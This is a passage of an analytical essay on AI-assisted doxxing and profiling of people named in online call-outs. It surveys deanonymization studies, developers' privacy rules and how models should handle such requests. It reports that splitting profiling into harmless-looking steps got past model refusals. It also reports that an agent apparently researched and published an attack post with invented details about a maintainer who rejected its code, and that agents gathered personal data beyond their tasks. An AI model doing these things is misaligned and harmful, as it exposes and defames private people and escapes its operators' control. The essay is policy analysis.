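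These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are surely better. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested old and new models on the same task, naming the people behind anonymised interviews. On a sample of 143 interviews, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 correctly named 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The sample included only interviews that at least one model had already solved, so these percentages are too high for interviews in general, but the gap between the models is real. Nobody has repeated the named-person test with models this recent.

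### Naming an unknown author

Wen and Li began with 1,250 real interviews about using AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. In a first pass, their system gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of these cases it had only found the published interviews themselves. They then ran the system repeatedly and counted a match as verified only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

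"Verified" is too strong a word here, because Anthropic hasn't said who the participants were, and a model that made the same mistake three times would have passed. The share is also hard to interpret, since some interviews may contain nothing that could identify anyone.

The researchers therefore built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit forum for answering questions from the public, and had a model invent interviews based on web pages those people had linked to. They removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges couldn't tell the invented interviews from real ones, and guessed correctly 49% of the time. The five best of the 15 configurations named between 47% and 48% of the people.

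Three models that anyone can download named between 15% and 28% without searching, apparently from what they had learned in training. Removing a web page therefore may not remove what a model has already learned about the person on it.

The models' own confidence ratings were surprisingly good at separating right names from wrong ones. For six of the configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence. Users could discard the other names, but those who didn't could do a lot of damage, because when a model had found the right name in its search results and still chose wrongly, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

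In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised the users' posts and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying very hard to hide, so someone who is would presumably be harder to identify.

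In their second test, which is more relevant to call-outs, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. With a threshold that kept errors to about one match in a hundred, it found 45% of their accounts, while a method adapted from older research found 0.1%. Everyone in the test had an account in the pool, which wouldn't be true of most people named in a call-out.

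This test combines the two tasks because it starts with a named person and finds what they posted under another name. If the pharmacy assistant had a pseudonymous account, a similar search might add years of remarks to the viewer's list.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, describe a system that reads an account's posts and builds a profile of its owner without naming them. It inferred an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 active Reddit users, including health problems and family troubles. On Twitter accounts, each profile cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with about an hour for a human.

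The researchers could not confirm the Reddit profiles with the users, so two researchers judged 1,000 of the attributes themselves. The team then used LinkedIn's search filters to look for the ten users with the most identifying profiles. They narrowed each search to fewer than five candidates, and one search to a single person. A profile from one site therefore usually left some doubt, even for users chosen because they were easy to identify.

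An AI agent may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of records, one anonymised and one with names, and set them ordinary analytical tasks. Claude 4.5, an Anthropic model, linked the anonymised record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked directly for the person's identity, GPT-5 identified the right person in 19 of 20. The researchers had built each pair so that a match existed, which makes unrequested identification more likely than it would be in ordinary office work.

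Ko and colleagues also used the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with users' names removed. They selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search named ten of the people, and the researchers found public evidence to support each answer. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about an illness or a divorce.

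### The tested defences

Many of the defences change a text so that it no longer reveals who wrote it. On Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, the 12 configurations they compared averaged 75% accuracy. Masking names and places with standard software reduced accuracy to 62%. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A small model trained to find and remove the most revealing phrases reduced accuracy about as much, without adding anything false.

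None of this would help the pharmacy assistant, because people already have her name and there is nothing left to anonymise. She would need a model that refuses to profile her, or sources that are harder to use.

Chen and colleagues tested the first of these by instructing the models inside their agent not to help profile private individuals. The instruction made almost no difference. The highest rate of failure or refusal was 7%, for GPT-4o at one stage of the process, and nearly all the other rates were zero. But when Wen and Li gave their models a similar instruction, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%.

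The two results differ because the requests were different. Wen and Li openly asked the models to identify someone. The IcebergExplorer agent gives a model many small jobs that each look harmless, such as judging whether a page is relevant or extracting facts from it. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about safeguards for the same reason. Gemini's own deep research mode refused to profile any of the 30 academics, but the same model refused only one of them when it worked inside IcebergExplorer.

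So an instruction might stop a viewer who types an angry question into a chat window, but not someone who can program. Its effect also varied by model. Under Wen and Li's privacy instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta, still named the right person in almost half the interviews. Of all the responses that withheld a name, 58% described the person in some detail, sometimes enough to find them with one search.

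Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the instruction. Two of the five best configurations in the main test used downloadable models.

The target could also plant instructions on a page to disrupt any AI model that reads it, a defense proposed in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024). When Chen and colleagues tried this, together with planted false data, it worked in at most 0.23% of cases. Even if it always worked, it would protect only pages that the target controls. The pharmacy assistant could plant text in her networking profile, but not in the county register or on the dance timetable.

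Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers remove hidden data from photographs, stop automatically linking people's profiles, and print initials where full names aren't needed. The community centre could probably advertise her class without her surname. These steps seem sensible and cheap, but the researchers didn't test them, and copies that already exist would remain.

### A neglected subject

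Most of these studies appeared in 2025 or 2026, and there seems to have been little earlier work. For *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading machine learning, language processing and security conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with models leaking their training data, and 43.6% with keeping users' data from the companies that run the models. Only 0.2%, or two or three papers, dealt with direct aggregation, in which a model gathers exact details about someone from across the public web.

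An AI model sorted the papers, and a check of 50 found it 96% accurate. At that rate, it would have missorted about 50 papers across the whole collection, so the true number on aggregation could be several times higher and still be tiny. The survey also left out law journals and conferences on how people use technology, where researchers may have studied the subject more.

Mireshghallah and Li think the larger topics dominate because established research communities work on particular techniques, such as encryption and training without central data collection. Those techniques protect data that somebody still holds privately, so they do little to protect a person whose details are on a staff page. In one of Mireshghallah and Li's examples, ChatGPT's deep research mode found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to the security questions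 that protect online accounts.

### Cost, skill and common names

With an AI agent, someone who wants a file on a person no longer has to find a shady dox-for-hire service and wait for it. That matters more than the agent's $3 cost, because some of those services already charged little more. Someone could also get files on 600 people for under $2,000 without hiring anyone.

The skill required is harder to judge. Research teams built the most productive systems, and Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and prompts. But Wen and Li's agents had only a search tool and a plain request, and the best one named nearly half the people. A viewer without technical skills could probably get a useful file from a good AI product today, if it didn't refuse, though the published tests of named people don't establish this.

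They also provide little evidence about people like the pharmacy assistant. In Wen and Li's test, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors, who share credits with large casts. A shop worker has no publication list, but she may have a register entry and a relative who posts a lot. No study reports how well an agent does with those. Nor did anyone compare an AI agent with an ordinary person who spends an evening using a search engine, which would show how much the technology adds.

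The most worrying gap concerns errors about people with common names. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that telling one John Smith from another takes extensive effort, but they don't report accuracy separately for common and rare names or say how many of the false facts were true of someone else. Facts about the wrong person may come in clusters, because an agent that accepts the wrong John Smith's profile will use it to choose its next searches. The affiliation it starts with should help it tell them apart, unless two people with that name work for the same large chain.

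Nobody has tested these agents on a person who was being called out at the time, either. The tests used academics and volunteers, and the web was mostly accurate about them. When strangers attached the name Steve Grove to an AI-made face, or blamed Cindy Rehberg for someone else's comments, the newest pages about those people were false. An agent that searched for either of them at the time might have included the accusation as fact.

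## What are assistants told to do with requests about a named person, and what do they do?

AI developers forbid using their models to harass anyone, and OpenAI also tells its models to withhold home addresses, even those already on the web. But an accurate, politely worded file on someone's job and conduct breaks few of these rules, and the categories that developers use to filter harmful answers mostly don't cover it either. Chatbots differ in what they reveal. In December 2025, the news site Futurism asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about 33 private people, and Grok gave current home addresses for 10 of them.

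### What users agree to

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model, and the company can suspend people who break it. The policy applies to the viewer who wants a file on the pharmacy assistant, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from giving him one.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. The rule explicitly covers compiling, and the viewer could break it without meaning any harm. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy whether information can be private when anyone can look it up. The pharmacy assistant's address might count as private. Her name and branch almost certainly don't, because her employer advertises them, so the rule probably doesn't prohibit compiling them.

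Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains the most specific ban. Users may not "compile dossiers or aggregate personal information on individuals" to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, and Anthropic gives doxxing as its example. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The clause has no exemption for public facts, so the ban covers compiling all five items about the pharmacy assistant if the viewer wants them for one of the prohibited purposes.

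Another clause in the policy covers building a profile of someone from several sources and disclosing it to third parties without that person's knowledge and consent, which the viewer did. However, Anthropic prohibits this only "in furtherance of" another use the policy bans. One such use is to shame or humiliate an individual, which raises the same difficulty as "shame" in Medium's 2018 rule. The customer would probably answer that he wants the pharmacy to treat people fairly and that any shame is incidental.

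Anthropic exempts journalism from this part of its policy, but only if the journalist isn't pursuing one of the banned purposes. This limits the exemption's usefulness, because a reporter who compiles a file to inform readers has no banned purpose and doesn't need the exemption, while one who wants to humiliate somebody doesn't qualify for it.

Anthropic also bans targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, including by analysing data collected earlier. The viewer's purpose matters less under this rule. If he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to go through years of the pharmacy assistant's posts, it might apply even if he only wanted to know whether she had a history of discrimination. A single search for her name is harder to call monitoring.

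Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026) applies the company's rules to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Users may not have agents compile profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive traits or personal circumstances. The pharmacy list mostly covers where a woman works and lives, so it fits this description poorly, although "personal circumstances" could be stretched to include her family.

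The other two companies' policies are vaguer. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans harassment, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but doesn't mention compiling public information about them. Its example of violating someone's privacy is using personal data "without legally-required consent", so the viewer would be more likely to break this rule in the EU than in most of the United States. Google may also make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, which most people who post call-outs believe is true of theirs.

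SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) now governs Grok, replacing xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the company issued under its former name. The current policy bans "stalking, doxing, or phishing" without defining any of them. The viewer would break this rule only by posting the address if doxxing is defined narrowly, as Sarah Jeong does, but the whole list would break it under the FBI's definition.

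| Usage policy | Rule on compiling | Information already public | Does the user's purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans aggregating and profiling "private or sensitive" information | Not addressed | Not under the privacy rule |
| Anthropic | Bans dossiers, and some profiles for third parties | No exemption in the dossier rule | Yes |
| Google | None | Not addressed | Public benefit may justify an exception |
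| SpaceXSI | None beyond the word "doxing" | Not addressed | Not addressed |

All four companies can act against an account, but they can't easily see the harm. Anthropic, for instance, monitors how people use its products, yet the conversation may contain only a question about who works at a pharmacy, and the viewer posts the answer somewhere else.

### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also write rules for the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, but a user can override a "user-level" default by asking for something different.

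OpenAI treats protecting people's privacy as a root rule and wants the model to refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, including details that are already on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context. A model should give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number, and it may list estate agents in a Texas suburb with their contact details, because the agents want customers to call.

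One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the pharmacy list. A user who says he wants a business partnership asks for everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. The answer that OpenAI marks as wrong includes a plan to collect names from LinkedIn, guess email addresses and test which ones bounce, and look up homes on Chicago's property information map. OpenAI evidently regards a home address as private even when it appears in a public property record, which is stricter than YouTube's position and similar to Meta's current one.

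A flat refusal is also wrong in this example. OpenAI wants the model to decline to give the private details and suggest another way to approach Acme. In the pharmacy case, that would presumably mean withholding the woman's address and explaining how to complain to the company. The *Model Spec* gives less guidance on the remaining items. OpenAI generally lets models provide work information such as her name and branch. Her sister's name and her Tuesday class are not obviously private on their own. OpenAI gives no example in which harmless details become private because somebody wants them together, though a model could infer from the remark about context that this can happen.

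Under OpenAI's rules, a model may translate, summarise or reformat material that a user supplies, even if it would have refused to provide the same content from scratch. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The reasoning is that someone who already has the information gains little from having it rearranged.

This seems right for a directory, whose contents are already in one place, but it is weaker for a compilation. If the viewer pasted in the staff page, the register entry and the dance timetable, and asked for a one-page summary of the woman they describe, the model would be the one combining them. OpenAI's limits on the exception might help, since the model may not fetch disallowed material from links, fill in missing parts, or assist someone who reveals an illicit purpose. But a viewer who does his own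 searching and doesn't reveal his reasons avoids all three.

When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the request, OpenAI wants its models to assume good intent, and it tells them not to question users in order to decide whether to refuse. Most people who look someone up have a decent reason, and a liar could easily answer any question. But this rule means the model usually has to judge a request about a named person by the information requested, without knowing whether a crowd is waiting for it.

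The rules on hostility are stricter for protected groups than for individuals, which matters for call-outs. Hateful content about a protected group, such as a race or religion, breaks a root rule. Abuse of an individual falls under a user-level default, which bans "gratuitous" abuse, harassment or negativity unless the user explicitly asks for it in a context that breaks no other rule. In OpenAI's harmless example, a balding professor wants the model to make fun of him. The default is less suited to a user who wants a harsh post about someone else, though harassment would still break the usage policy. A calm account of what the pharmacy assistant did probably isn't gratuitous.

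OpenAI's list of mistakes a model can make when carrying out a task includes sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that social media may then amplify. OpenAI also wants models to cite sources for personal data where possible. Citations would have helped anyone checking the claims about Cindy Rehberg, the school administrator blamed for a stranger's comments about Charlie Kirk. But they would also have made the false claims look better supported, because there were already plenty of posts to cite.

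OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the privacy rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made a larger revision, reorganising its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when it explains what root rules are for.

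### Combining as a risk, and privacy as a value

OpenAI came closer to addressing the mosaic effect in February 2025, in the system card for deep research, its tool for long web investigations. A system card describes a model's risks and the developer's precautions. OpenAI recognised that a model which searches and reasons could bring together details about a person that are scattered over many websites. It had long trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even one available online. For deep research, it updated its rules on personal data and prepared new training examples and tests.

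In a separate summary of its privacy practices, OpenAI likewise says it trains its models to decline requests for certain data about individuals "even if publicly available". Both precautions concern what the user asks for, so they should work well against a request for an address but are less likely to work against a program like IcebergExplorer, which splits the job into steps that each look harmless.

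Anthropic relies less on specific rules. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to weigh many values, including individual privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, and access to information. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover catastrophes such as biological weapons and do not include doxxing. Claude can therefore treat the same fact differently in different requests, which a fixed list of private items would not allow. This flexibility also makes it harder for the pharmacy assistant, or anyone else, to predict what Claude will tell a stranger about her.

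### Hazard taxonomies

Developers can't have a person read every answer, so they also use automatic filters and tests. These depend on a hazard taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. Llama Guard, a model that Meta lets anyone download, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and gives the harm category. Since 2024 its categories have largely followed those of MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AILuminate benchmark tests how often models give harmful answers.

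Both define the privacy hazard as sensitive, "nonpublic" personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. The word "nonpublic" excludes public information, as YouTube's exemption does. The table shows how the main categories in Llama Guard 3 apply to the viewer's request for a courteous, fully sourced and accurate report on the pharmacy assistant.

| Category | What it covers | Why the report may not match |
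|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Sensitive, nonpublic personal information | Every item comes from a public page |
| Defamation | Statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation | Every statement is true |
| Hate | Demeaning or dehumanising people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability | It criticises one woman for something she did |
| Violent crimes | Enabling or encouraging violence | It contains no threat or call for violence |
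| Non-violent crimes | Enabling or encouraging other crimes | Compiling public facts is rarely a crime without a hostile purpose |

Each definition is reasonable by itself. A defamation category that included true statements would cover a lot of news reporting, and a hate category that included criticism of individuals would cover most political argument. But a compilation can hurt somebody without containing anything secret, false, bigoted or threatening, so it can fall outside every definition.

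Llama Guard 3 has no separate category for harassment. OpenAI's free moderation tool has one, but it covers harassing language towards a target, and the tool has no category for privacy. The viewer's list contains little text, and none of it is harassing.

Filters may be even less likely to catch the report if the viewer presents it as a defence of rights. Suppose he says that a pharmacy refused a disabled customer and that he is documenting the employee responsible. The hate category exists to protect people like the customer, and the request puts the viewer on their side. A filter trained to distinguish bigotry from opposition to it should let this request through, and that would usually be the right result. A lawyer preparing a discrimination complaint might ask for much the same thing in similar words, so the filter can't distinguish a report meant for a tribunal from one that will be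 posted under a video with thousands of angry comments.

The address may be an exception. Neither definition makes clear whether a county register entry is "nonpublic", and a strict filter could well flag a private person's home address whatever its source. The name, employer, sister and dance class are much more likely to pass.

This gap affects testing as well as filtering. If a benchmark's privacy questions cover only nonpublic information, a model can score very well and still compile a file of public information on anybody for a user who asks politely. Developers could fairly easily close part of the gap in Llama Guard, because its category definitions are part of its instructions and users can rewrite them. It is harder to write a definition that blocks a viewer's request for such a file but allows a lawyer's.

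### Asking Grok for addresses

A written rule is weak evidence of what a chatbot does. OpenAI warned in the 2025 *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully reflect it. The company gave the same warning about the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Futurism tested Grok by entering the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, together with the word "address". Grok returned a current home address for 10 of them and an outdated one for another seven. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, citing privacy.

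The sample is small and Futurism chose the names, so the results don't show that Grok could give the home addresses of 30% of the population. The comparison between chatbots is more informative. All of them presumably had access to the addresses, since people-search sites publish them widely, but the other three companies had trained or instructed their models not to provide them.

The seven outdated addresses could still cause harm, because an angry stranger who goes to one will find whoever lives there now. That person has even less to do with the call-out than the target's relatives do, and has no way of knowing that a chatbot gave out the address.

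Futurism's reporters didn't have to give a reason, pretend to be someone else or split the request into harmless-looking parts. A usage policy's ban on doxxing achieves little in that situation, because the user breaks the rule only when he publishes the address, and by then the model has already supplied it.

However, the test was about single facts. A chatbot that refuses to give an address may still write two pages about the same person's career, relatives and old opinions. We can't tell from Futurism's result how often an ordinary user would get such a file from an ordinary chatbot. The result also describes Grok in late 2025, and companies can change this behaviour quickly.

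### The agent that wrote about Scott Shambaugh

All these rules assume that a person asks for the information. In February 2026, an AI agent apparently decided by itself to research someone and publish the result.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution and had set that task aside for newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

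In his own post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had gone through his past contributions to the project to argue that he was a hypocrite, since he had made similar improvements himself. It had also searched the wider web for information about him and speculated about his motives, suggesting that he felt threatened. It described the rejection as discrimination, in the language of injustice. He objected that it presented invented details as fact.

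The post was a call-out with a small compilation attached. Much of the material was public, and Matplotlib's discussions are open so that people can examine maintainers' decisions. A contributor can fairly criticise how a maintainer handles contributions, so the code history was relevant to the accusation in a way that the pharmacy assistant's dance class is not. The guesses about his insecurities are harder to defend. The invented details might have counted as defamation if they were damaging enough, but without them the post, much like the pharmacy report, would not have fit any category in a hazard taxonomy. The post's author even claimed to be the victim of discrimination.

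The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh and denied telling it to attack him or reading the post before it appeared. If that is true, rules about purpose are very hard to apply. Anthropic bans compiling a dossier "in order to harass", but the operator would have had no such intention, and it is unclear what it would mean to prove that the agent did. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by making users responsible for their agents' compliance with its policy, including when the agents use browsers and other tools, so an operator could break the rules by being careless.

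That helps only if somebody can identify the operator and the company whose model was running. The operator said the agent switched between models from several providers. If so, each company would have seen only some of the work, perhaps a search or a draft, and possibly none saw that the agent was assembling a case against a named man.

The only evidence of how much the agent did alone is the operator's account, and a person who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. Shambaugh was also better placed than most targets. He understood what had happened, had his own audience, and could publish a widely read reply, whereas the pharmacy assistant would have found out about a post like this from her manager.

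## What would contextual integrity ask of an assistant researching a called-out person?

Under contextual integrity, an AI assistant should usually explain what a call-out is about and help people complain to someone who can act on it. It should rarely look up where the target lives or who their relatives are, even when that information is in public records. Deciding whether to give a name is harder, because it depends on who will see it next, which is seldom clear.

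This doesn't mean the model should say as little as possible. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, quote Nissenbaum's rejection of definitions that equate privacy with secrecy or with minimising data. If the model refused to discuss the pharmacy video, the viewer would have only the customer's caption to rely on.

### The answer is a new flow

A viewer who searches the county register himself sees an entry much as the county intended. If he asks a model where the woman in the video lives, that creates another information flow, with the model as sender and him as recipient. The subject is a person accused of discrimination, and the information is where to find her. The transmission principle is that a company's product gives the information to anyone who asks, and neither the county nor her manager published anything on that condition.

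Chen and colleagues use contextual integrity to describe a stranger who profiles someone with AI. They treat whoever published the original page as the sender and the stranger as the recipient, which gives the model no role of its own. That description suits a search by hand, but a model also selects the facts, combines them and puts them into words.

The AI assistant's answer therefore needs judging as well as its lookups. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a similar problem in groups of cooperating AI agents, using invented scenarios in which no single agent reveals anything sensitive, but someone who collects several agents' replies can infer something sensitive. A filter that checked each reply separately would pass them all. It could also pass the pharmacy assistant's register entry and class timetable one at a time, and miss what they reveal together.

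The lookups still matter, because agents often collect more than they need. A model asked what happened at the pharmacy, for example, has no reason to open the property register. All ten agents tested in *PrivacyPeek* (2026) took in data outside the scope of their tasks, at rates from about 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take in more out-of-scope data. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 had only to analyse a data file. When it couldn't open the file, it tried workarounds and then gathered material about the file's owner.

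### Unknown purposes and growing files

To apply the theory, a model needs to know the recipient's role, and it usually has only the user's word for that. Even a truthful answer may not show that the user should have the information. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes scenarios in which the person asking has a legitimate role, but only in another setting. The pharmacy's payroll clerk, for example, may see the woman's address at work but has no claim to it as someone who watched the video.

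The final audience is just as uncertain. If the model assumed that every answer might end up under an angry video, nobody could use it to look up an old colleague. But it can take account of what it learns from the conversation. Suppose that 1,000 people ask where a private person lives, and ten of them want to harass that person. Half of those ten mention a call-out, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Harassers would then make 1% of all the requests, but about a third of the 15 or so that mention a call-out. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones, but a model would be right to ignore a call-out only if it were a very weak clue.

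Requests that are harmless separately can also add up to a profile of someone. *CAMP* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a banking assistant their name in the second turn of an eight-turn conversation and their employer in the fifth. A filter that checks each message separately misses the profile. *CAMP* is about what users reveal about themselves, but a model that reveals facts about somebody else has the same problem. It should judge each new answer together with the ones it has already given. The viewer can get around this by opening a new conversation or switching to another company's product, so it works best against people who haven't thought of doing so.

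### Six requests about the pharmacy assistant

Suppose the viewer gives a model a link to the video and makes six requests in a row.

| Request | The flow | The likely norm | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A summary of public posts and reports, to someone who saw the video | People may discuss a public dispute, but an accusation isn't a finding | Answer |
| How do I complain to the pharmacy? | A company's contact details, to someone with a complaint | The company publishes them for this purpose | Answer |
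| What is her full name? | A name from the staff page, attached to the face in the video | Customers may know who serves them; the video's audience has a weaker claim | Narrow, or ask the purpose |
| Where does she live? | A property record, to someone angry about her work | The register shows who owns what | Decline |
| Who are her relatives? | Her sister's name and profile, to a stranger | Families share such things with people they know | Decline |
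| Write a post with all of this | Everything above, to the video's audience | None of the original settings supports it | Decline that version and offer a narrower one |

The model should explain what happened without simply repeating the most popular posts. As Cindy Rehberg discovered, the newest pages about an accused person may be false. The model should say that the clip doesn't show what led up to the refusal and that the customer's explanation is an accusation. It can leave out her name, which the viewer hasn't asked for and doesn't need in order to follow the dispute.

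Helping with a complaint is easier still, because the complaint goes to a manager who can ask the employee for her side, and the company can decide how seriously to take someone who only saw a video. The assistant doesn't need to ask the viewer why he wants to complain.

Whether to provide her name is the hardest decision. If he wants to write to the pharmacy, the branch, date and time are enough, so the model can offer to draft the complaint with those. The model then doesn't need to ask about his motives, which he could easily lie about. Asking is more useful when a truthful answer would change what the model provides. For instance, a tribunal form might require the employee's name.

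How the model would get the name also matters. A model could reasonably tell a user who works at a branch, since the manager published that information, but decline to identify the woman in a viral clip by matching her face to a staff photograph. Every further search about her would start from that match. A search for a full name can also turn up names that a person no longer uses. Mireshghallah and Li mention transgender people's former names among the details that AI search tools have exposed.

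Where she lives has no bearing on whether she discriminated, and most honest purposes don't require her address. The viewer can send a letter to the pharmacy, and a lawyer can handle legal papers.

Should the model at least mention that a property register exists? A test question in *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) asks who lives at a certain address. One model replied that it didn't know and suggested a property website or a local estate agent. The automated judge marked the reply unsafe because it helped the user find out. That seems harsh for a question with no sign of hostility, particularly as the reply contained no information about anyone. In the viewer's conversation, though, the same suggestion would save him much of the work.

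Her sister has the strongest claim to be left out, but a model may easily overlook her. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how models handle information that involves several people, and the eight open models it covers struggled to protect people other than the main subject. A model that withholds the pharmacy assistant's address might still mention who tagged her in a birthday photograph. An exception would be a relative who is part of the accusation, such as a sister who manages the branch and throws away complaints about her.

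By the sixth request, the viewer might have found all five facts himself and pasted them in, and OpenAI's allowance for reformatting material that a user supplies might then cover the request. Under contextual integrity, it makes little difference who did the searching, because the flow that matters is to the video's audience. The model could instead draft a post that describes what the clip shows, names the branch, says what is still unknown and asks the company to respond. He could add her address in ten seconds, but some people who ask for everything haven't thought about the sister and may be content with the shorter post.

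### "A search engine would show it anyway"

This objection is mostly right about her name and branch. If her name appears at the top of an ordinary search for the pharmacy's staff, a model that withholds it inconveniences honest users and hardly protects her.

It is less convincing for the rest of the list. Search engines don't always show what is public, partly because they too remove results. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) reports that after the European Court of Justice ruled against Google in 2014, Google evaluated more than 2.1 million web addresses that people wanted removed from searches for their names, and had removed roughly 43% of them by August 2017. In one of Google's examples, it removed pages showing a woman's address. A model that read those pages and repeated the address would undo that decision.

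A search engine also leaves the user to open the pages, work out which ones are about the right person and put the facts together. That work took the viewer an evening. If it made no difference, people would have little reason to want a model to do it for them.

### Journalists, employers and people in danger

Refusals can fail people with good reasons to ask, such as a reporter who wants a company director's filings or a homeowner who wants to know whether a builder is licensed. Contextual integrity supports answering both, since these records exist so that people can check on directors and builders. Developers also recognise the danger of refusing too much. In OpenAI's examples, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, withholding a mayor's contact details on privacy grounds is a mistake.

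A model told to be careful about privacy may also withhold information it should share. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise meetings that contained both a secret and news that everyone needed. Step-by-step privacy instructions cut leaks of the secret from 23% of cases to 2%, but raised omissions of the news from 12% to 32.5%. Splitting the work among three AI agents reduced this trade-off, with one arrangement leaking the secret in 8.5% of cases and omitting the news in 10%.

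The hardest case is a request from someone who is afraid of a former partner. She may need to know whether he has moved nearby, which means asking where a private person lives. A man who is hunting for the partner who left him can tell the same story. If the model declines all such requests, it protects her from being found this way but also withholds information she may need.

Narrowing the answer works less well here than it does for the pharmacy complaint. The model could say only whether the person lives within five miles of a given place. But he could ask about other places until the answers, each harmless alone, together pointed to a single street. Unlike a model, a court or a victims' organisation can check who is asking, so the model should probably refer her to one. Referral will sometimes be too slow, and anyone who defends refusal should admit that.

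### Choosing between causes

A model, like a moderator, can usually judge whether a piece of information is relevant to an accusation without taking a side. Weighing up call-outs in this way might still seem like choosing who deserves to be targeted, which the Oversight Board doubted Meta could do.

Sympathy for the user shouldn't change this either. Seven of the 18 people Zhan and colleagues interviewed about being doxxed had tried to dox their attackers in return. One explained that no effective system had offered protection. All seven stopped before publishing anything, because of the legal risk or because they doubted it would help. Their grievances were much stronger than the viewer's, but the address of an attacker's parents would have been no more relevant to them than the sister is to the pharmacy dispute.

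The last stage of Nissenbaum's test goes beyond relevance and requires someone to weigh the values on each side. If a model does this from scratch in every conversation, its developer's politics or the user's phrasing may determine the result. A developer would do better to publish default answers for the common cases, so that critics could check whether the model treats similar requests from opposing camps the same way.

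### The case for supplying whatever is lawful and public

Someone could reject this whole approach and argue that a model should supply any information that is lawfully public. Legislators opened the property register, presumably after considering the homeowners, and an unelected company that withholds its contents is overruling them. Withholding also favours people with money, because a landlord can pay an investigator to look into a tenant, while the tenant may have only a chatbot. And if the viewer publishes a vicious post, he is to blame for it.

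These are good arguments, and I think they justify a presumption in favour of answering. They also show a weakness in rules that ignore context. OpenAI treats home addresses as private even when they are in a property register, but someone who wants to buy the empty house next door can ask who owns it, and that is what the register is for. Contextual integrity is more permissive than OpenAI's rule in this case.

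But opening a register to people who search it doesn't oblige anyone else to deliver its contents. Finland published everyone's taxable income and still stopped a company from sending it out by text message. Most supporters of this position would presumably also withhold an address from a user who said he was going there to frighten somebody. If so, they accept that context can matter, and the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence of hostility a model needs. Their position should usually prevail for an ordinary question about an ordinary person, but it is much weaker when a user asks for a called-out woman's relatives.

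### Benchmarks for keeping secrets

Researchers have tested models against contextual integrity since at least 2023, but they have mostly studied whether a model leaks information entrusted to it, which is a different problem.

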